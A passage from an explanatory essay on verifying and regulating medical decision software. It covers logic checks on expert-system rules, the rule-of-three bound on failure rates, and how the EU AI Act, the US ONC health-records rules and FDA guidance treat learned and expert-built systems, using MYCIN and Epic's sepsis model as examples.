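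The same method finds rules that can never apply. It would have caught the blood lead alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital, whose two empty conditions always counted as false. It also finds redundant rules. A rule is redundant if other rules already reach the same conclusion for every patient it covers. Redundant rules can cause errors because an engineer may later correct one copy but not the other, and because a program like MYCIN counts the same evidence twice.

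These checks cover every patient the program could represent, without the solver having to test them one by one. Individual testing would be impractical for a program with 46 yes-or-no inputs, which has about 70 trillion possible patients. Checking for conflicts means comparing pairs of rules. XCON's 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, which is a lot for a person but usually manageable for a computer, although some logical problems of this type take very long to solve.

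Passing these checks doesn't show that the rules are medically right. A program that recommended the wrong drug for every infection could pass them all. The India ink case would probably have passed the gap check, because a different rule applied to the patient and pointed to a virus. The amiodarone alert would have passed the check for dead rules, because patients with the old drug code still met its conditions. A conflict between rules also isn't always a fault, since MYCIN's rules were supposed to supply evidence both for and against a conclusion.

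Developers also test rules on cases, and reading the rules helps them choose the cases. If a rule changes at age 12, patients aged 11 and 12 are the obvious tests, since the rule treats all ages on the same side of the limit alike. A neural network has no short list of limits to test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

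$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases would be less than 5%.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the approximation gives 30%) |
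| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

MYCIN missed no treatable organism in the ten cases of its 1979 evaluation, but by this reasoning it could still have missed one in about a quarter of similar cases. One failure in 30,000 cases raises the bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000. To bring it back down, the tester would need about 47,000 cases in total, with no further failures.

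The test cases have to be independent. Epic's sepsis model updates its score several times an hour, so 30,000 scores might come from only a few hundred patients. The test cases also have to come from the conditions in which people will use the system. In the invented example of the scanner mark, no number of scans from hospital A could have shown how the model would do at hospital B. Random sampling also can't show how a system will do against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses, as KataGo's record before the ring attack illustrates.

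The bound also applies only to the average over all patients, so a test that looks very strict can provide little information about patients with a rare disease. If they make up 1% of the 30,000 cases, the test includes 300 of them, and the bound for that group is only 1 in 100.

Someone has to know the right answer to every test case, which is expensive if it takes a panel of specialists. The bound applies only to the version tested. After refitting a model, its developers can rerun the stored cases, but if they keep adjusting the model until it passes them all, those cases no longer give an independent estimate.

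The arithmetic is the same for an expert-built system, but its developers can add other evidence by checking the logic and asking a specialist to review each rule.

### What safety engineers expect of learned parts

Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aircraft engineers set numerical limits on how often hardware may fail, but deliberately don't do this for ordinary software. Instead, they require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would be more serious. Pai expects regulators to require both a rigorous process and a limit on failures for learned components.

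A trained model that has stopped learning is deterministic in Pai's account, so it makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input. Its failure rate is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model is wrong on input $x$ and 0 if it is right, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often that input occurs. If the mix of inputs changes, the failure rate can change even though the model hasn't.

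Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network examines 12 camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. A failure counts as minor because the pilots should also see the sign. The target for the network, which allows for the number of signs and the length of a flight, is no more than two failures in 10,000 flights. By the rule of three, supporting that target through sampling alone would take about 15,000 flights without a failure. The 12 images don't count as 12 separate trials because a dirty lens could spoil them all.

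The failure rate of written rules also depends on which patients arrive, so Pai's formula applies to them too. Exempting them from numerical limits makes sense if the main risk is that a programmer implemented the design incorrectly, but it makes less sense for a medical expert system, whose rules may be wrong even if the program follows them perfectly.

The National Academies are more optimistic about learned systems in their 2025 report on safety-critical applications. They describe rule-based decision systems as limited in changing or unknown situations, and learned ones as much more adaptable. But their own examples include learned systems that failed to adapt. The drones that lost after a small change to the track had learned from experience, and they also mention similar results in car-racing games. Learned systems may be easier to adapt because engineers can retrain them, but a finished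 model won't necessarily cope with a change by itself.

One of the report's formal findings describes future infrastructure, such as power and transport networks, that can "learn and improve performance". This would make testing harder, because a system that keeps learning in service soon differs from the version that passed the test. The Academies found that, in surgery, developers mostly use machine learning for one part of an operation, such as identifying organs or tracking instruments. Failures are easier to define and count in such narrow tasks.

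### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act applies only to an "AI system", so developers have to consider the rest of the law only if their software meets that definition. Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on a machine, works with some autonomy, and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. It may adapt after people start using it, but it doesn't have to.

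Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", a description that seems to fit expert-built systems. The same recital includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. People define those rules too, so the two passages support opposite conclusions about whether the Act covers expert-built systems.

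The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI. They exclude systems that only follow fixed instructions, without learning or logical inference, as basic data processing. On this reading, MYCIN is AI because its engine chains rules together, and the amiodarone alert probably isn't, because it only compares a record with a few fixed conditions.

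However, a later paragraph refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules, without explaining how these differ from the expert systems that count as AI. When the Commission published a draft, Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) said that the examples had no obvious underlying logic and that the contradictions in the recital had been "replicated and magnified", a problem that remains in the final text.

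The guidelines also exclude some learned systems from the definition, including traditional methods such as linear and logistic regression, on the ground that these don't go beyond basic data processing. They treat long-established use as a sign of this. The passage is mainly about systems that improve mathematical optimisation, so it isn't clear that it would exempt a logistic regression that predicts illness. If it does, the Act covers the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which is built from decision trees, but not the first, a logistic regression that does the same job.

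The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission expects the vast majority of systems that qualify as AI to face no requirements under the Act, because its main requirements apply only to prohibited, high-risk and certain other uses.

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight and adequate accuracy. A 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The second group should include most medical software. EU medical device law applies separately, according to what the software is for, so a program outside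 the AI Act's definition can still be a regulated device.

### The American health-records rule

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but most hospitals buy certified software because they need it to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's 2024 HTI-1 rule separates *evidence-based* decision support from *predictive* decision support. The predictive kind covers models that "derive relationships from training data" and use them to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation, according to the definition quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

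HTI-1's distinction between predictive and evidence-based tools is close to the one between learned and expert-built systems, and it is clearer than the European distinction. Under HTI-1, a logistic regression fitted to patients' records is predictive, however old the method is, and an alert that a specialist wrote from a guideline is evidence-based.

From January 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how it will be monitored. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

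In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the disclosure and risk-management duties along with much else. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports two of ONC's reasons: a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC received more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

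ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, but still made the planned cuts to decision support. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that on 28 December 2026 the disclosure duties end for both predictive and evidence-based tools, and the risk-management duty ends for predictive tools.

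The rule keeps one requirement for evidence-based tools, on user feedback. It is worth having, because Wright and colleagues found malfunctions by reading the comments doctors typed when they overrode alerts. But expert-built tools will now have a requirement that learned ones don't, which is odd, because ONC introduced the distinction partly to make learned tools more transparent.

National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC relied on developers' accounts of how little most clinical users engaged with the information. That is believable, since a doctor treating a patient has no time for 31 items. But low use by doctors is weak evidence that the disclosures were useless, because a hospital can also use them when it decides whether to buy a tool or switch it on. One person at the hospital learning that Epic dated sepsis from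 the start of treatment could have helped every patient there, even if no doctor ever opened the page.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Legal 500 suggests. Large hospitals may succeed, but a small one that depends on a single supplier probably has less bargaining power.

### Can the doctor review the basis?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance replaces a 2022 version that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, said was stricter than the law.

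Software has to meet four criteria to escape regulation as a device:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of the kind that come from a diagnostic instrument.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

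The quoted words come from the statute, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. None of the criteria mentions machine learning, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the new guidance doesn't address AI specifically. A chest X-ray program is a device because it reads images, whether it is a neural network or written by hand.

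How a system was built matters most for the fourth criterion. CITI Program, a training provider, says the FDA wants developers' disclosures to include the inputs, the method, the data behind the method, the validation and the known limits. DXplain could probably meet the criterion, since a doctor can click on a disease and see which findings support it. The FDA's examples of software that can escape regulation include lists of possible diagnoses, drug interaction checks and guideline matching, according to Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026).

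A language model is harder to classify, because the reasons in its answer don't record how it produced the recommendation. A well-sourced answer could qualify if "basis" means the medical case for the advice, but not if it means everything that determined the output, which no current language model can fully show. The experiments in which doctors followed wrong advice even when given heat maps or genuine sources suggest that the chance to review is a weaker safeguard than the law assumes.

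Urgent advice usually fails the fourth criterion, however good the explanation. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, and Covington points out that the new version moves it to the fourth. That makes more sense, because a doctor with only minutes to act can't review much.

A significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve planned changes in advance, under a *predetermined change control plan*. In its 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the developer can make those changes without returning to the FDA each time.

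Such a plan could suit a sepsis model that each hospital refits to its own records. It might require every refitted version to reach a minimum sensitivity on local patients whose records the developers had kept out of training. It would not cover unplanned changes, such as a response to a new pandemic. The law applies to devices in general, so an expert-built device could have a plan too. A plan for MYCIN might have allowed new rules for additional organisms, provided that the developers reran every stored case after each addition.

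### The sepsis model under each regime

When Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, the FDA already regulated medical devices, but the AI Act and the health-records rule on predictive tools came later. The next table shows how each regime would apply to the model under rules that are in force now or soon will be.

| Regime | Would it cover the model? | What would it require? |
|---|---|---|
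| EU AI Act | The first version is doubtful because it was a logistic regression; the second is covered | From August 2028, the duties for high-risk systems, if the model is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| US health-records rule, from January 2025 | Yes, both versions | 31 disclosures and risk management |
| The same rule, from 28 December 2026 | Yes, both versions | Neither of these |
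| FDA device rules | Probably both versions, because the advice is urgent | Evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale, and review of significant changes |

Under Docnotes' reading of the 2026 FDA guidance, the agency still regulates software that detects sepsis from real-time data. Such regulation would have let the FDA question Epic's labels before any hospital bought the model. Full answers to the health-records rule's questions about data and validation should also have revealed that Epic used bills to identify sepsis cases.

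Neither regime would necessarily have revealed how poorly the model performed at Michigan. Epic could truthfully have disclosed its own, higher performance figures, and a single review before sale is likely to miss a weakness that appears only at a new hospital. Hospitals would still have had to monitor the model while using it.

The amiodarone alert would have received much less attention. It is probably not AI under the European guidelines. It is evidence-based under the American health-records rule, and it would probably fall outside FDA regulation, because a yearly thyroid test isn't urgent and a doctor can easily check the reason for it. Yet nearly 10,000 alerts failed to appear, and no regime in the table would clearly have required anyone to count the missing alerts.

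### Regulating by technique or by use

The main argument for regulating by technique is that different systems need different evidence. Regulators can reasonably require the developer of a learned system to describe its training data and labels, which a specialist's hand-written rules don't have. A hospital can ask who wrote each of those rules and why, as MYCIN's records showed, but nobody can answer that for a single parameter in a neural network. Learned systems can also pick up patterns that nobody intended, so their developers arguably should have to check for such patterns.

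Regulating systems according to technique also spares hospitals a lot of paperwork. Brigham had 201 active alerts, most of them presumably as simple as the one for amiodarone. If each had needed a regulator's approval, the hospital would probably have written fewer, and some patients would have missed useful reminders.

The argument for regulating by use is that patients are harmed in the same way whatever the technique. Applicants to St George's lost interviews because of hand-set weights, just as they would have with a learned model that had the same bias. That program is hard to classify by technique, because Franglen tuned its weights to match past decisions. The seven-line stroke list of Letham and colleagues is also hard to classify. A program found it in patients' records, but a specialist could have written the same seven lines, and they would be just as accurate and risky.

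Where the line is drawn can also affect what developers build. If the AI Act covers decision trees but not logistic regression, a company has a reason to keep using logistic regression, the simpler model. This might be good if the simpler model is easier to check and nearly as accurate. Keeping the simpler version of Epic's model would have been a mistake, since the version with decision trees did better at all four health systems that compared the two.

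Use-based rules also have loopholes. Docnotes argues that the FDA's guidance lets sophisticated software avoid oversight if its developer presents it as decision support, keeps it away from urgent decisions and explains it well enough. A developer can therefore describe a product differently instead of making it safer. Regulators would also have to decide how much harm justifies oversight, which is harder than determining whether a program learned from data.

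Combining the two approaches seems better than choosing one. Regulators would use the likely harm from a failure to decide whether a system needs oversight and how strict it should be, and the technique to decide what evidence the developer has to provide. Aviation, as Pai describes it, comes close to this, because the severity of a failure sets the standard for every component, and learned components are expected to need failure-rate targets as well as a rigorous process. For a system like Color Health's, in which a language model reads the record and written rules determine the advice, the developer would have to check the rules for conflicts and gaps, and separately sample enough records to show how often the model misreads them.
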